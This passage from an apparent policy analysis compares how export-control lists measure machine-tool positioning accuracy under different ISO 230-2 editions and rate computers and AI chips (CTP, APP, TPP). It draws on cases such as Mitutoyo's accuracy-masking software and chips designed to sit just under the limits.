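The Nuclear Suppliers Group did not follow Wassenaar in adopting the 2006 edition. In 2012, the Bureau of Industry and Security also converted US entry 2B201, which implements the Group's machine-tool controls, to that edition, because the Bureau and the US Department of Energy wanted one standard for all machine tools on the US list. The Bureau acknowledged that the Group had not yet made the change but expected it to do so eventually.

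Eleven years later, the Group's control list still cited the 1988 edition. Members approved that list at a plenary in Buenos Aires in July 2023, according to the Nuclear Suppliers Group's *NSG Part 1 & 2 Control Lists Updated* (2023). They had also revised the list in 2019, when they replaced an outdated unit of mass in the entry for mass spectrometers to remove a possible legal loophole. The International Atomic Energy Agency circulated that revision as *Communication Received from the Permanent Mission of Kazakhstan* (2019), and the covering letter mentions no change to machine tools. The 2023 list cites the 2009 edition of the standard for coordinate measuring machines, so the Group does not keep old editions as a general rule. One plausible explanation for keeping the 1988 edition is that any new edition for machine tools would reopen an argument about the limits, and every member would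 have to agree on the outcome.

The cited edition of ISO 230-2 may now be changing. The Nuclear Suppliers Group updated its list in July 2024 and announced another update in July 2025. The *Summary of 2025 amendments to Annex I to Regulation (EU) 2021/821* lists the July 2024 version as a basis for the EU's controls. The Czech State Office for Nuclear Safety's draft *Decree amending Decree No 376/2016 on dual-use items in the nuclear area* (2025) cites ISO 230-2:2014 for turning and milling machines but keeps the limit at 6 μm. For grinding machines, it keeps the 4 μm limit under the 1988 edition, but its exception for jig grinders uses 4 μm under the 2014 edition.

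The next table applies three versions of the nuclear control to the invented machines, assuming they are milling machines with short axes and too few coordinated axes to need a licence on other grounds.

| Text | Edition | Limit | Steady machine | Erratic machine |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear Suppliers Group, July 2023 | 1988 | 6 μm | 5.7 μm, covered | 6.2 μm, not covered |
| US entry 2B201, as amended in July 2012 | 2006 | 4.5 μm | 5.3 μm, not covered | 4.3 μm, covered |
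| Czech draft, 2025 | 2014 | 6 μm | 5.3 μm, covered | 4.3 μm, covered |

So officials from three governments could apply what began as the same limit and disagree about both machines. The Czech version covers the most machines because it combines the old number with the new formula. This tightens the control, whether the Czech drafters intended that or meant only to update the citation.

A single country can also have several editions in force, as the UK does in entries 2B001 and 2B201. A separate UK schedule, *Other arms- and WMD-related goods and technology*, covers machine tools outside those two entries if their accuracy is 30 μm or better under the 1988 edition.

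### Fixed or moving references

The main argument for an undated reference is that it would have kept every list on the same edition. It would also have spared governments much redrafting. For the 2012 switch, the Bureau of Industry and Security had to amend several entries, the technical notes and a definition. In 2B201 it had to remove the quotation marks around "positioning accuracies" because they pointed to a definition that did not match the new standard.

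An undated reference would have changed the formula in December 1997 while leaving the limit at 6 μm. A machine with an accuracy of almost 9 μm under the old formula could have come under control immediately, if nearly all its error was scatter. ISO approves a standard when at least 75% of the member bodies that vote are in favour, and those bodies include many from countries outside Wassenaar. Whether a national legislature may let such a vote change its law is a separate legal question.

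Revising a standard can also change its clause numbers. The Nuclear Suppliers Group attaches its extra test conditions to "paragraph 3" of the 1988 edition, which contains the rules on temperature and warm-up. In the 2014 edition, those rules are in clause 4, and clause 3 contains definitions. The definition of UPR cites clause 3.21 of the 2014 edition, but in the 1997 edition the same quantity is in clause 2.18. A reference that moved automatically to each new edition could point to the wrong paragraph.

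A dated reference requires manufacturers to keep running an old test, but for machine tools this adds little work. The same readings usually work for both calculations, because the cycle and the minimum number of approaches are compatible, and the builder only has to multiply s by 3 instead of 2. The main difficulty is with machines that have left the factory, when the readings are gone and only a figure in a brochure remains.

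Even a dated citation can leave the required test unclear. ISO states in the foreword to the 1988 edition that its references to other international standards mean the latest edition unless it says otherwise, so those standards can change while the 1988 text stays the same. ISO also amended the 2014 edition in 2016, and a citation of "ISO 230-2:2014" does not make clear whether the amendment counts.

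On balance, a dated reference is better for a test that decides whether an item needs a licence. In this case it led to delay and inconsistency between lists, but a careful reader can see these problems and a government can correct them. With an undated reference, the first person to notice a change may be an exporter who has been shipping a machine without a licence for years.

A dated reference still needs someone to review it and a way to choose the new limit. Before switching editions, a regime could collect E and s for a few hundred real machines and count how many would change status at each possible limit. It could then choose the limit that changes the status of the fewest machines, or openly decide to change the status of some. This is possible only if testers keep the individual readings, because a single value of A cannot be separated into the part that repeats and the part that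 does not.

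## Whose measurement counts: samples, stated values and uncertainty

The builder of a machine tool usually produces the figure that decides whether the machine needs an export licence. The test takes a laser, a trained operator and hours of warm-up, and the licensing officer sees only the paperwork. *日工会発行文書の解説* (久良, 2024), a training text for JMTBA members, describes two ways to classify a machine in Japan, either by measuring that machine or by using a "stated value" for the whole model. The text includes a specimen check sheet, which an employee of the builder fills in and signs. The employee records the serial number, the times of the warm-up and the test, the supply voltage and the accuracy of the instrument. The overall answer on the sheet is yes only if every individual answer is yes.

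### One value for a whole model

Testing every machine would be expensive for a builder that ships hundreds a year. Technical Note 5 in a 2020 version of *Category 2*, the part of the UK list that covers machine tools, therefore allows builders to use a stated value for each linear axis of a model instead. The builder selects five machines of the model and measures the UPR of each linear axis under ISO 230-2:2014. The mean of the five results for an axis is that axis's stated value.

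Suppose the x-axis of a milling machine is less than 1 m long, and the five machines have UPRs of 0.80, 0.85, 0.90, 0.95 and 1.10 μm. The mean is 0.92 μm, just above the 0.9 μm limit. If the other axes are worse, no machine of this model needs a licence, although three of the five are at or below the limit. The worst machine raises the mean above the limit, since the other four average 0.875 μm.

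An average can also work against the exporter. Results of 0.75, 0.80, 0.85, 1.00 and 1.05 μm have a mean of 0.89 μm, which brings the whole model under control, including the two machines that are not accurate enough to be controlled individually. But the note says only that a builder "may" use a stated value, so the exporter could presumably test those two machines individually and ship them without a licence. Nothing in the note stops a builder from choosing whichever method is more favourable in each case.

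Whether 0.92 μm meets the limit also depends on the number of decimal places, which the note doesn't specify. Japan's licensing authority, the Ministry of Economy, Trade and Industry (METI), includes specimen forms in its circular on stated values, *工作機械の位置決め精度等の申告値について* (2016). These forms give the mean to a hundredth of a micrometre but the stated value only to a tenth, and they cut off the last digit instead of rounding, so a mean of 0.69 μm becomes 0.0006 mm (0.6 μm). On such a form, 0.92 μm would become 0.9 μm and the model would meet the limit, as would a model with a mean of 0.99 μm.

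The Nuclear Suppliers Group has the same five-machine procedure for positioning accuracy, but a builder may rely on the result only if it is "provided to, and accepted by, national authorities". Technical Note 5 has no such condition, but METI requires acceptance for both kinds of control, and a stated value takes effect only when the ministry issues an acceptance slip. The builder must submit the calculation tables and charts for every axis of all five machines and keep the file for at least five years, or seven if the machine falls under the nuclear entry. Such files would also help a regime convert its limits to a new edition of the ISO standard.

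### Choosing the five

Technical Note 5 says only to select five machines of the model. METI adds that machines belong to one model only if they share the design specifications that affect positioning and the builder makes them by the same method. It also requires the builder to pick the five at random from the most recent production and state in writing that it has done so. If the choice looks contrived, the ministry can ask for measurements of other machines.

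This may not be enough to catch a determined builder. The serial numbers on one specimen form run from 1234 to 1253, so the five machines come from a run of twenty. Suppose that UPR values for a model are normally distributed, with a true average of 0.80 μm and a standard deviation of 0.115 μm between machines, as in the first example above. A random sample of five will average below 0.9 μm about 97% of the time. A builder that quietly measured all twenty and submitted the worst five would typically report about 0.94 μm. Every figure in the file would be genuine, so the ministry would have little reason to suspect anything. It would be safer for the authority to choose the serial numbers from a production list, but METI's circular leaves the choice to the builder.

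Even an honest builder's result depends partly on chance. If the true average is 0.92 μm and the spread is the same, about one random sample in three will have a mean of 0.9 μm or less. Two builders with identical products could therefore end up on opposite sides of the limit.

Some of the variation comes from the test and not from differences between machines. 久良 presents the results of running one machine back and forth 75 times and calculating the repeatability at each end of the axis from every five round trips. The first set gave between 3.9 and 5.6 μm, because the machine was still warming up. The last seven sets were much steadier, but they still varied. Applying the UPR definition to the two end positions gives these values:

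| Set | 9 | 10 | 11 | 12 | 13 | 14 | 15 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| UPR from the two ends (μm) | 0.95 | 0.72 | 1.05 | 0.54 | 0.99 | 0.89 | 0.92 |

Three of the seven are within a 0.9 μm limit and four exceed it. A proper test uses at least five positions, so its results would be the same or higher, but there is no reason to expect them to vary much less.

A tester who could choose among these sets could decide the machine's legal status. JMTBA's guideline removes that choice. Once the results at both ends and in both directions differ by no more than the control limit over three successive sets, the tester must use the next set. Here sets 9 to 11 were the first to qualify, so the builder had to use set 12, which happens to be the lowest of all.

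### Reaffirmation every eighteen months

A sample represents the machines that a builder was making at the time, and production can change later. Technical Note 5 therefore has a safeguard for models that fall just outside the control. If the stated value of any axis is no more than 0.7 μm above the limit, the builder "should be required to reaffirm the accuracy level once every eighteen months". With a limit of 0.9 μm, this covers stated values up to 1.6 μm, including the model with a mean of 0.92 μm.

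In Japan, the acceptance slip for such a model expires after eighteen months. To renew it, the builder measures machines made since the ministry issued the last slip, and may include the old ones only if it has made fewer than five new ones. Slips for models further from the limit do not expire, although a change in the regulations can cancel them.

The safeguard limits the effect of drift but does not remove it. If assembly improves two months after a renewal and the average UPR of new machines falls from 0.92 to 0.85 μm, the builder can keep exporting them without a licence for another sixteen months. A redesign, however, creates a new model that needs its own stated value, at least in Japan.

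The 0.7 μm margin is the same for every limit, which is hard to justify. The limit for a five-axis milling machine with 4 m of travel or more is 6.0 μm, so a model with a stated value of 6.8 μm never has to be reaffirmed, even though that value is only 13% above the limit. A short-axis model's stated value has to be 78% above its limit for the model to be exempt. If less precise machines also differ more from one another in micrometres, as seems likely, the margin is too narrow for long axes.

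### Reporting a worse figure

A manufacturer that wants to avoid needing a licence benefits from stating a worse performance figure, and customers don't complain when a machine performs better than stated.

The best-documented case began in 1993, when Japan refused the instrument maker Mitutoyo a licence to send measuring machines to Iran. According to Lieggi and Toki's *The Mitutoyo Case*, the company's leaders then planned to get round the law. The plan relied on software that made the machines appear too inaccurate to need a licence. A foreign subsidiary sent the customer the real software, and Mitutoyo staff from Japan installed it. The Japan Times' *Mitutoyo used software to mask accuracy of nuke related gear* (2006) reported that the developers called the masking software COCOM, after the Cold War export-control committee.

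Lieggi and Toki estimate that Mitutoyo exported 10,000 highly accurate devices without proper licences in the decade it used the software. The scheme was discovered because international nuclear inspectors found one of the company's machines in Libya's former weapons programme, not because anyone in Japan repeated a measurement. In 2007, a court gave four former executives suspended prison sentences and fined the company ¥45 million, and the government restricted its exports for three years. The control lists rate a measuring machine by its most accurate configuration, but this helps only if officials know about that configuration.

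King's College London's *Export control violation by Japanese machine tool manufacturer* (2015) describes a simpler method used at Horkos, a Japanese machine-tool builder. Staff falsely labelled machine tools as lower-specification models, and the company exported about 650 of them without licences between 2000 and 2008. Known customers included car makers in China and South Korea, according to World Nuclear News' *Japanese toolmaker accused of illegal exports*. Employees reportedly told the police that licences took a long time to obtain, so the motive may have been convenience. A court convicted four people in July 2009 and fined the company ¥47 million.

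Both accounts describe companies misreporting what they were shipping, not slanting a sample of five. Misreporting is easier, and no sampling rule would have prevented it. METI's main answer to this risk is to restrict who can submit a stated value. Its circular *直線軸位置決め精度の申告値について* (November 2009) already required builders to have an internal programme for complying with export law, and the 2016 circular keeps the requirement. Officials could also compare the stated value with the builder's brochures and with the acceptance tests it runs for customers. They could then ask a builder to explain why it promises buyers 0.8 μm but declares 1.0 μm to the ministry.

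### Which axis counts

A machine has several linear axes, and some may be more accurate than a limit while others are not. Older control texts covered machines with a positioning accuracy better than the limit along "any" linear axis. The drafters evidently meant that one such axis was enough, but an exporter could read "any" as permission to choose the axis, and would naturally choose the least accurate one.

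Wassenaar closed this gap at the December 2011 plenary by replacing "any" with "one or more". The Bureau of Industry and Security explained that Wassenaar intended the new wording to keep anyone from classifying a machine by its worst axis alone. The Nuclear Suppliers Group's 2023 text still uses "any linear axis".

In an example from 久良, a machining centre (a milling machine that changes its own tools) has one rotary axis and three linear axes, each longer than 1 m. The limit for linear axes of that length is 1.1 μm. The x-axis has a UPR of 1.2 μm, the y-axis 0.9 μm and the z-axis 1.1 μm. The machine needs a licence because its y- and z-axes are at or below the limit, but an exporter who could cite the x-axis alone would not need one. A version without the rotary axis has too few axes to be controlled, but JMTBA holds that the technology needed to achieve the precision of its y- and z-axes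 still requires a licence.

The stated-value procedure partly undoes the "one or more" rule, because it averages each axis separately. On one of METI's specimen forms, the average UPRs of the three axes are 1.20, 1.40 and 1.04 μm, all outside a 0.9 μm limit. Yet two of the five machines have z-axes of 0.77 and 0.85 μm, and a third has a y-axis of 0.87 μm. Tested individually, three of the five would have an axis within the limit. (The specimen machine has only three axes and so falls outside 2B001 anyway, but the arithmetic would be the same for a model with a rotary axis.)

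### When the result is close to the limit

The Nuclear Suppliers Group's list defines measurement uncertainty as the range around a result that contains the correct value with 95% confidence. An annex to ISO 230-2 explains how to estimate it for a machine tool. ISO's 2011 draft of the current edition lists the measuring device, its alignment with the axis, the correction for temperature, and drift in the surroundings among the sources of uncertainty.

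The control lists disregard measurement uncertainty, which under Technical Note 6 "shall not be considered". The Bureau of Industry and Security added an equivalent note to the US list in 2012, without giving a reason. If the builder measures 1.0 μm with an uncertainty of 0.3 μm, the true value could plausibly be from 0.7 to 1.3 μm, but officials compare only the 1.0 μm figure with the 0.9 μm threshold, so the machine needs no licence.

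General metrology treats such cases more cautiously. Under ISO 14253-1, a standard for deciding whether a workpiece or instrument meets its specification, measurement uncertainty counts against whoever has to prove the point. A supplier proving that a part is within tolerance needs a result that is inside the limit by a safety margin, and a customer proving that it is not needs a result that is outside by a margin. JCGM 106, a guide from a joint committee of international measurement organisations, calls this margin a guard band and explains how its width divides the risk of a wrong decision between the two sides.

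An export control could apply a guard band in either direction. The table uses the limit of 0.9 μm and, for simplicity, a guard band equal to the full uncertainty of 0.3 μm.

| Measured UPR | Direct comparison, as in the lists | Exporter must prove the machine is outside | Government must prove the machine is inside |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 μm | Licence | Licence | Licence |
| 0.8 μm | Licence | Licence | No licence |
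| 1.0 μm | No licence | Licence | No licence |
| 1.3 μm | No licence | No licence | No licence |

If the exporter has to prove that a machine is outside the limit, the machine needs a licence unless its result is above 1.2 μm. Few sensitive machines are then exported without a licence, but exporters have to apply for licences for many machines that are outside the limit. If the government has to prove that a machine is within the limit, only machines with results of 0.6 μm or less need a licence, and the risk falls on the people the controls are supposed to protect.

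Comparing the measured result directly with the limit divides the risk of error between the government and the exporter. If the errors follow a normal distribution and nothing else is known about the machine, a result of 1.0 μm means there is about a 25% chance that the true value is within the limit, a risk the government bears. At 0.8 μm, there is the same chance that the true value is outside the limit, and the exporter bears that risk.

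The lists' approach makes practical sense. Laboratories estimate uncertainty in different ways, so a guard band would give each a slightly different limit, and the states agreed on 0.9 μm, not 1.2 or 0.6. A mistaken licence requirement also causes an exporter delay and paperwork, which is a smaller loss than scrapping a good part.

However, direct comparison does not discourage the careless testing that can keep a machine outside the limit. If exporters had to prove that their machines were outside the limit, they would have a reason to test carefully. Reducing the uncertainty from 0.3 to 0.1 μm would lower the result they needed from 1.2 to 1.0 μm.

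A regime could keep the direct comparison and still address this problem by setting a maximum uncertainty for a valid test. The Nuclear Suppliers Group partly does this by requiring the instrument to be four times as accurate as the machine. The technical notes to 2B001 have no such requirement, so under Wassenaar's text a builder can ignore the uncertainty, however large.

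## Computer ratings that are calculated instead of measured

Export controls on computers avoid sampling and measurement uncertainty by calculating a rating from the data sheet instead of testing the machine. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *A Practitioner's Guide to Adjusted Peak Performance* (2006) lists four requirements for such a rating: it must be easy to complete, independent of software, open to government audit, and able to give a single number for any computer.

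An alternative to a calculated rating is a benchmark, a standard program that the tester times on the machine. A benchmark also gives a single number, and officials can check it by rerunning the program. But the result depends on the software as well as the machine. According to the guide, careful tuning and an efficient compiler (the program that translates source code into machine instructions) can in some cases double an application's speed.

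If the threshold were a benchmark score of 10, an exporter could avoid the licence requirement by tuning the software badly. A computer that scores 14 with well-tuned software might then score only 7, and the buyer could raise it back to 14 by installing better software. This would not work with a rating based only on hardware.

### Why the first formula failed

From August 1991 to April 2006, the rating was Composite Theoretical Performance (CTP), expressed in millions of theoretical operations per second (MTOPS). The formula counted arithmetic on short numbers toward the rating. Cheap mass-market processors later gained extra circuits for this arithmetic, mainly to handle sound and video, which raised their ratings. In the rule that replaced CTP, the Bureau of Industry and Security (2006) said that counting these operations overstated the scientific power of such systems by up to a factor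 of two.

CTP also arguably understated the power of vector supercomputers. A vector processor applies one instruction to a long row of numbers, which suits large scientific simulations. An ordinary "scalar" processor handles numbers one at a time or in small groups. Because CTP overrated scalar machines and underrated vector ones, it no longer ranked computers by their usefulness for designing weapons.

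The calculation had become difficult too. Clock frequencies rose nearly a hundredfold while CTP was in force, and the number of logic gates on a chip rose at least a thousandfold. Exporters sometimes needed proprietary design details to work out a computer's rating, and even then, according to the guide, experts had difficulty agreeing on the correct value.

Faster computers also forced governments to keep raising the limits, and they did not always do so consistently. Until 1998, US national security controls began at 260 MTOPS, and a separate provision exempted computers of up to 500 MTOPS from a special review. The main limit then rose to 2,000 MTOPS, but officials overlooked the exemption's 500 MTOPS limit, so the regulations kept an exemption that no controlled computer could qualify for.

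Several replacements for CTP had been under discussion since 1999. The simplest was to count a computer's processors, while others accounted for the speed of its memory or internal connections. The Bureau rejected them because they raised problems of definition or required even more proprietary data. In 2005, the United States and Japan proposed Adjusted Peak Performance (APP), which a US advisory committee of industry and government members had developed. The Wassenaar states accepted it unanimously.

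### Working out Adjusted Peak Performance

APP counts only additions and multiplications of floating-point numbers that are at least 64 bits long. A floating-point number is stored as digits and an exponent, much like scientific notation. With 64 bits, it can hold about 16 significant digits, which scientific simulations often need. A processor that cannot do 64-bit floating-point arithmetic has a rating of zero, however fast it is at other work.

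For each processor, the exporter multiplies the clock frequency, F, by the largest number of 64-bit results the processor can produce in one clock cycle, FPO:

R = F × FPO

The rating of the whole computer is the weighted sum

APP = W₁R₁ + W₂R₂ + … + WₙRₙ

where W is 0.9 for a vector processor and 0.3 for any other. The unit is the weighted teraflop (WT), a trillion weighted operations per second.

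One of the guide's examples uses AMD's Opteron, a mass-market processor. It runs at 2.6 GHz and produces two results per cycle, so R is 5.2 billion operations per second, or 0.0052 teraflops. Multiplying by 0.3 gives 0.00156 WT. A server with four of these processors has a rating of 0.00624 WT.

The next table compares four large computers from the guide. Peak speed is the sum of R over all processors, before weighting. The guide does not specify the size of the Ethernet cluster, so the table uses an assumed size of 1,024 servers.

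| Computer | Processors | Peak speed (teraflops) | APP (WT) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cray X1E | 1,024 vector processors | 18.4 | 16.6 |
| Cray XT3 | 4,096 Opterons on a proprietary network | 21.3 | 6.39 |
| Opteron cluster | 4,096 Opterons in servers on an Ethernet network | 21.3 | 0.00624 |
| SGI Altix 4700 | 10,240 Itanium 2 processors in 20 nodes | 65.5 | 0.983 |

The X1E has the highest rating despite having the lowest peak speed. Most of the difference between it and the XT3 comes from the weights, which reflect how much of its peak speed each type of computer achieves in practice. The Bureau chose 0.9 after analysing applications and results from High Performance Linpack, a benchmark in which a computer solves a large set of linear equations. It called 0.3 a rough approximation of the relative performance of non-vector machines.

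APP therefore depends on benchmarks, but exporters do not have to run any. The weight applies one figure to a whole group, as a machine-tool builder's stated value does. The Bureau acknowledged that high-performance computers varied widely in efficiency, but a scalar machine that achieves 60% of its peak speed on real work has the same weight as one that achieves 10%.

The definition of a vector processor creates a sharp boundary. Among other things, a processor must have at least eight vector registers (small internal stores) that each hold at least 64 numbers. The X1E's registers hold exactly 64. If Cray had built them to hold 63, the 1,024-processor machine would have had a rating of 5.5 WT instead of 16.6, although its users would hardly have noticed a difference.

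When calculating APP, the exporter must also assume that a computer can carry out several operations simultaneously if the manufacturer's manual or brochure claims that it can. A company that wanted a low rating would therefore have to advertise its computer as slower. Intel publishes APP values for its processors, calculated from its own data sheets, but gives no warranty that they are accurate.

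A few designs cannot be rated from a data sheet alone. On the Sun Fire T2000, eight cores shared one floating-point unit, and each core had to wait 26 cycles between additions. The correct value of FPO was therefore 8/26, although a quick look at the design might suggest 1. The SRC-7 used chips whose circuits the user could reconfigure, so it had no fixed number of operations per cycle. The guide instead used an experimentally measured figure of 50 per chip.

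### Which processors to add together

The XT3 and the Ethernet cluster have the same number of equally fast processors, but their ratings differ by a factor of 1,024. Under the 2006 rules, an exporter added up all the processors on a specially designed network such as the XT3's, but not those in separate servers on a standard network such as Ethernet or InfiniBand. A cluster of any size on a standard network had the rating of its fastest server.

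An Ethernet cluster is slower than the XT3 on problems that require processors to exchange data constantly, but surely not a thousand times slower. The rule was written this way because anyone could buy ordinary servers and connect them with ordinary cables, so controlling the finished cluster would have achieved little. When the Bureau of Industry and Security set the first limit at 0.75 WT, it pointed to Chinese clusters already on the Top500 list of the world's fastest computers. The rating therefore partly reflects what buyers could get elsewhere, even though it looks like a measure of speed.

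When the limit was 0.75 WT, an XT3 needed a licence if it had at least 481 processors, and an X1E if it had at least 47. The limit has since risen about 93-fold, to 70 WT in the UK list of December 2025. The United States has sometimes had a different limit. A comment summarised in the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) gave the US limit as 29 WT, "soon to be 70 WT".

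The Wassenaar states narrowed the rule on adding processors in December 2014, and the Bureau of Industry and Security adopted the change in May 2015. Exporters now add up only processors that share memory, whereas a specially designed network used to be enough. The Bureau said this focused the control on the more capable shared-memory computers. Each processor in the XT3 has its own memory, so the whole machine's rating would probably fall by a factor of 4,096, to the 0.00156 WT of a single processor.

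This leaves very large computers with separate memories almost outside APP. The US Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2022) addresses some of them separately by controlling items intended for a "supercomputer" in China. Its definition includes any system with a theoretical capacity of at least 100,000 teraflops in 64-bit arithmetic within 41,600 cubic feet (about 1,180 m³). All processors within that space count toward the total, whatever type of network connects them.

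### Operating modes and later upgrades

Some processors can run in several modes, for example with different numbers of active circuits. The guide requires the exporter to use the mode with the highest rating. As with measuring machines, the buyer can choose the mode after delivery.

Spare processors do not count if the manufacturer has reserved them to replace failed ones and programmers cannot use them. Processors that only run disks, screens or communications do not count either. These exceptions are reasonable, but they mean an official may need to know more about a computer than how many chips it has.

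A manufacturer may ship a computer with some of its capacity disabled and enable that capacity later for a fee. Under the guide, the exporter rates such a computer by its performance as shipped, provided that only the manufacturer or its authorised agent can increase that performance. The exporter must calculate the rating again after an upgrade.

Suppose that under the 2006 rules a manufacturer exported a machine like the XT3 with 400 of its 600 processors active. Its rating would be 0.62 WT, below the 0.75 WT limit. Activating the other 200 later would raise the rating to 0.94 WT, but the whole machine would already be abroad. The control would depend on the manufacturer keeping the means of activation to itself and applying for a licence before using it. After the Mitutoyo case, a government might hesitate to rely on a manufacturer to do this.

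### A separate rating for AI chips

APP is a poor guide to a chip's value for AI, because AI developers mostly use shorter numbers, often of 16 or 8 bits. A chip that did only such arithmetic would rate 0 WT, however well it trained AI models. In October 2022, the United States therefore introduced a new rating for individual chips under entry 3A090. The rating was the bit length multiplied by the speed in trillions of operations per second (TOPS), and the threshold was 4,800.

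The 2022 rule did not define "operation". AI chips spend most of their time multiplying two numbers and adding the result to a third. If this counts as one operation, a chip that does it 300 trillion times a second with 8-bit numbers rates 2,400. Counting the multiplication and the addition separately gives 4,800, which meets the threshold. In its 2023 rule, the Bureau of Industry and Security accepted that the calculation was ambiguous and replaced it with Total Processing Performance (TPP). It considered writing a practitioner's guide, as it had for APP, but simplified the calculation instead.

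Entry 3A090 defines the new rating as

TPP = 2 × MacTOPS × bit length

MacTOPS is the maximum number of combined multiplications and additions per second, in trillions. The formula doubles this number to match data sheets, which count each combination as two operations. An exporter can therefore usually calculate the rating by multiplying the advertised speed by the bit length. If a chip contains several processing units, the exporter adds up their ratings.

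Nvidia's A100, a data-centre chip that came out in 2020, shows how the calculation works. The speeds are the peak figures that Nvidia advertises.

| Type of arithmetic | Speed (trillions of operations per second) | Bit length | Speed × bit length |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8-bit integer | 624 | 8 | 4,992 |
| 16-bit floating-point | 312 | 16 | 4,992 |
| 64-bit floating-point | 19.5 | 64 | 1,248 |

The highest value counts, so the A100 has a TPP of 4,992 and meets the 4,800 threshold. The 8-bit and 16-bit results are equal because halving the length of the numbers doubles the speed. APP uses only the last row of the table. The chip's APP is 19.5 × 0.3, or 5.85 WT, far below the 70 WT limit.

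Nvidia also advertises a 16-bit speed of 624 trillion operations per second for "sparse" matrices. A matrix is a table of numbers, and if half of them are zeros in a suitable pattern, the chip can skip the zeros and finish in half the time. Using the sparse speed would double the TPP to 9,984. Entry 3A090 excludes it by requiring the speed for dense matrices, in which the chip processes every number. Without this rule, one exporter could rate the same chip twice as high as another.

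### Chips designed to stay below the limits

The 2022 rule covered a chip only if it could also transfer data to other chips at 600 gigabytes per second or more. The A100 reached exactly that rate. Nvidia then offered the A800 in China. It had the same calculating speed as the A100, and so the same rating of 4,992, but its transfer rate of 400 gigabytes per second put it outside the control.

For many purposes, the slower connection was a small disadvantage. The Bureau of Industry and Security said in 2023 that it had learned of chips outside the 2022 limits that offered "nearly comparable" capability for training AI models. The limits in its new rule omit the transfer rate, although the bureau told a commenter in the same document that the revised entry retains it.

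After the Bureau removed the transfer rate, buyers could still avoid the control by buying a larger number of smaller chips. The Bureau therefore added "performance density", which is TPP divided by the chip's area in square millimetres. The calculation includes only logic circuits with non-planar transistors, the three-dimensional type used in recent chips. The A100 has an area of 826 mm² and a performance density of about 6.0. The table shows the combinations that the 2023 rule controls.

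| Tier | TPP | Performance density |
|---|---|---|
| Upper (3A090.a) | 4,800 or more | Any |
| Upper (3A090.a) | 1,600 or more | 5.92 or more |
| Lower (3A090.b) | 2,400 to under 4,800 | 1.6 to under 5.92 |
| Lower (3A090.b) | 1,600 or more | 3.2 to under 5.92 |

A chip with a TPP of 2,000 and an area of 300 mm² has a density of 6.7, so it falls in the upper tier even though it has less than half the TPP of an A100. However, a chip with a TPP of 1,599 is outside both tiers at any density, and three of them have a combined TPP of 4,797. The three chips would need more connections and more space than one large chip, so this workaround is expensive but possible.

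There is also an exception for chips with a TPP below 4,800 that the maker has not designed or marketed for data centres. It covers many chips for games and home computers. But two chips with identical specifications could have different legal statuses because their makers sell them differently, so the formula alone no longer determines a chip's status.

Nvidia responded to the 2023 limits with the H20. Its advertised 16-bit speed is 148 trillion operations per second, which gives a TPP of 2,368, just below 2,400. Its area is about 814 mm², so its density is 2.9, below the 3.2 that would bring it into the lower tier at that TPP. Yet the H20 moves data to and from memory about twice as fast as the A100, and this rate often limits how fast a trained model produces answers. In April 2025, the US government told Nvidia that the H20 needed a licence anyway.

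### H200-class chips in 2026

The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) uses TPP for another purpose, to determine how officials review licence applications. Until January 2026, officials presumed that they would refuse a licence to export an advanced AI chip to China. They now judge applications case by case if the chip has a TPP below 21,000 and a memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes per second. Chips below these limits still need a licence. The change applies only to exports from the United States to users in China or Macau.

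The rule names two chips that qualify, Nvidia's H200 and AMD's MI325X. Calculated from advertised speeds, the H200's TPP is about 15,800, more than three times the 4,800 limit. The MI325X has a TPP of about 20,900, just below 21,000, and a memory bandwidth of 6,000 gigabytes per second. The Bureau probably decided which products it was willing to consider and then set the limits to fit them.

The 2026 rule also uses TPP as a unit of quantity. An applicant must show that the total TPP of a product sent to China and Macau will be no more than half the total TPP of the same product shipped to US customers. The applicant must also report the chip's memory bandwidth, its data transfer rate to other chips and its peak power consumption, and explain any change to the specifications since launch.

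For these exports, an independent laboratory must check every shipment before it leaves the United States. It can test a sample instead of every chip, but the laboratory chooses the sample, whereas Japanese machine-tool builders choose their own samples. The laboratory must have its headquarters in the United States and no financial interest in the sale beyond its fee. The Bureau can disqualify a laboratory at any time and for any reason.

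The laboratory has to confirm that the TPP is at or below the figure in the application, but the rule does not specify a test method. This gap matters because TPP is a theoretical maximum, and a test can show only what a chip achieves with particular software. If the application lists a 16-bit speed of 989 trillion operations per second and the laboratory measures 800, the chip may be exactly as described, or it may be capable of 1,200 with better software. Only a result above 989 would prove the application wrong. To rule out hidden capacity, the laboratory would also have to examine the chip's design and clock frequency, and two laboratories might do this differently.

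### What a formula gains and loses

The main advantage of calculating a rating is that anyone with the specifications can check it. In one of its examples, the Bureau of Industry and Security rates a Dell server chip at 0.00168 WT. The chip has two cores, each running at 2.8 GHz and producing two results per cycle. The Bureau's figure is the rating of one core, and the correct figure for the chip is 0.00336 WT. A reader can find this mistake in a minute without equipment, even years after publication. Finding a similar mistake in a machine-tool test would require the original readings or another day of laser measurements.

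A formula also gives a definite rating before the product exists. That certainty helps honest companies plan, but it also makes it easier to design a product just outside the control, such as a chip with a TPP of 2,368 when the limit is 2,400. A machine-tool builder could not aim so precisely at a repeatability of 0.91 μm.

A rating calculated from a formula can miss differences in useful performance. Nvidia's H100 and H200 have the same calculating speed and therefore the same TPP, but the H200 has more memory and about 40% more memory bandwidth, and Nvidia advertises it as up to 1.9 times as fast at running one large language model. The 2026 rule partly makes up for this with a separate limit on memory bandwidth, but a regulator who adds a limit for each thing the formula misses gives up the simplicity of a single number.

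Formulas also go out of date as designs change. CTP was in force for almost 15 years, while the chip rating of October 2022 had to be rewritten after one year. A measured benchmark would stay closer to what customers value, but ratings would again depend on software, which the guide was meant to avoid. For AI models, the nearest equivalent of a calculated rating is the amount of computation used in training, which some laws already use as a threshold. A capability test cannot be independent of software in the same way, because the model is itself software and its score will depend partly on the other programs the tester runs with it.

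## The legal status of a privately written standard cited in a control list

A law can make an outside document binding by citing it, which lawyers call "incorporation by reference". The UK government did this in its export-control list when it defined a milling machine's repeatability by clause 3.21 of ISO 230-2:2014. The clause has the same legal force as if it were printed in the list. Yet ISO is a private body that holds the copyright, and nobody elected the committee that wrote the clause.

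ISO 230-2 only defines a quantity, whereas many cited standards impose duties. If a building code requires fire doors to comply with a standard, a builder who fits a weaker door breaks the law, but under ISO 230-2 a company may build machines with any repeatability. The duty to obtain a licence comes from export-control law, and governments chose the 0.9 μm limit.

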